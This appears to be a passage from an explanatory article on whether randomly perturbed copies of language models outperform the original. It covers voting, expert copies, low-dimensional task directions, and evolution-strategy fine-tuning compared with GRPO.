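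These results show that large gains from voting do not imply that better models lie nearby in weight space. In another test that supports this conclusion, averaging the weights of selected copies into a single model changed OLMo's accuracy by between −1.5 and +3.3 points across seven tasks. If the copies had shared a strongly useful direction, averaging would have kept it while canceling most of the unrelated noise.

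A third test is weak evidence. Dufour and colleagues found that the 50 best corruptions were no more aligned with one another than random ones. But even if all 50 had succeeded because of the same gradient, the first-order formulas predict that the cosines between them would be less than one billionth. The measured cosines varied by about 0.005, so the test could not have detected such a small alignment.

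They also suggest that the two kinds of noise behave alike because, for small σ, a change in the weights mainly shifts the token scores in proportion to σ. On Countdown with OLMo, this linear approximation predicted 90% of the changes in the top-ranked token at σ = 0.001, 76% at 0.002, and 25% at 0.006. The explanation therefore fits RandOpt's weaker noise better than the σ of 0.005 used for the maps. Their language experiments also stop at seven billion parameters, whereas Gan and Isola found the largest share of improving copies in the 32-billion-parameter model.

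### Copies that really are better

Some individual copies still beat the original model on new questions. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested randomly changed copies of 18 language models individually, without combining their answers by vote. For most models, they drew 300 copies at each of six noise levels, scored them on 32 GSM8K questions and retested the best 20 on 64 others. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the retest.

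They found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested copies qualified, but the average hides a wide spread:

| Model | Share of the 20 retested copies that were experts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12% |
| Ten other models | 3% or less |

With only 64 questions, a copy no better than the original could pass by luck a few percent of the time, so the last row is hard to distinguish from zero. The high figures are far too large to be luck, so selection does sometimes find a better copy. But those copies may not have acquired new mathematical skill, since Gan and Isola attributed many of the GSM8K gains in the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, to formatting.

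The model with 27 billion parameters had far fewer experts than the one with three billion, which is evidence against the idea that experts simply become more common as models grow.

Gröger and colleagues ran the same search for nine narrower behaviors, such as answering in French or repeating only the last word of the input. The search found experts in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behavior. To see why, they trained a small change that produced each behavior, then measured how far they could rescale or rotate that change before it lost half its effect. Random search succeeded in none of the quarter of cases that tolerated the least rescaling or rotation, and in 17% of the quarter that tolerated the most. Twelve successes are limited evidence for a general law, but the pattern is what one would expect if random noise produces these behaviors by chance.

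### Few directions matter for a task

The trained change in these experiments was a "shift adapter", which adds a vector to the model's internal state after each layer, the same for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, it raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, reached 74.5%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Gan and Isola also cite Morris and colleagues, who taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

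If only r directions in weight space matter for a task, noise with standard deviation σ per weight moves the model by about σ√r along those directions, however many parameters it has. The search is effectively over r dimensions instead of billions.

Such small changes seem limited to bringing out abilities that pretraining has already built, which would explain why random search fails on untrained networks. In tests by Gröger and colleagues, a shift adapter learned to sort lists of invented words by their first letter or by the number of words, both of which simple measurements could already recover from the model's internal state. It stayed near chance at counting vowels, which those measurements could not recover.

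Direct evidence about the gradients of large models is weaker. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that gradients for one task varied along only a few directions in small models. In a Qwen model with three billion parameters, the measured number of directions was clearly lower than in a random control. In a seven-billion-parameter model, it was about the same as in the control, so the small number of directions could have been an artifact of the small sample.

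### Fine-tuning with random directions

Evolution strategies use random corruptions more efficiently than RandOpt does. They add up the noise from a set of noisy copies, weighting each copy's noise by its relative score, to estimate the gradient of the score. They then move the parameters in that direction and repeat from the new position. This is a form of zeroth-order fine-tuning, which trains a model using only measurements of its performance, without backpropagation.

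Each update still points almost entirely in a useless direction. As with the combined draws, its alignment with the gradient is about √(N/k), which is only 10⁻³ for N = 1,000 copies and k = 1 billion parameters.

Curvature determines whether so poor a direction is good enough. Suppose that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and that the curvature along the gradient is λmax. An update of length s with this alignment lowers the loss through slope by sG√(N/k). Curvature adds back s²Nλmax/(2k) for the part along the gradient, and about s²tr(H)/(2k) for the rest, which is simply a random corruption. With the best choice of s, the loss falls by

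(G²/(2λmax)) × N/(N + r),

where r is the effective rank, tr(H)/λmax. The first factor is the most that a step along the exact gradient could achieve. So about r copies are enough for half the benefit of a full gradient, and k no longer appears in the formula.

In the million-parameter example with 100 directions of curvature 10, r is 100. An estimate from 100 copies has an alignment of 0.01 with the gradient, but the best update along it lowers the loss by 0.025, half the 0.05 achieved with the exact gradient. That update is 5 units long instead of 0.1, but the extra length does little harm because most directions are flat. If all million directions were equally curved, 100 copies would give only 0.01% of the gradient's benefit. Real training needs more copies because this calculation assumes that the loss is measured exactly and that the second-order expansion holds over the whole update.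 It also needs more if the gradient lies along a flatter direction.

Gan and Isola tested an evolution strategy that Qiu and colleagues published in 2025. It ran 167 updates with 30 copies each, about the same number of evaluations as RandOpt. They gave the same amount of computation to GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. The accuracies below are for one trained model giving one answer per question:

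| Model and task | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9 | 48.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 32.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.2 | 85.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 10.0 | 60.3 |

Across six models and seven tasks, the evolution strategy scored higher than GRPO in 29 of 42 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. GRPO failed to improve Llama on Countdown, which suggests that its settings were poor for that task, so these results don't establish that random directions work better than gradients.

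Better formatting could explain part of the evolution strategy's gains, but voting can't, because each score comes from a single model. The method achieved these gains by combining information from thousands of copies, whereas the best single copy of OLMo on Countdown scored only 2.4 points higher than the original on new questions.
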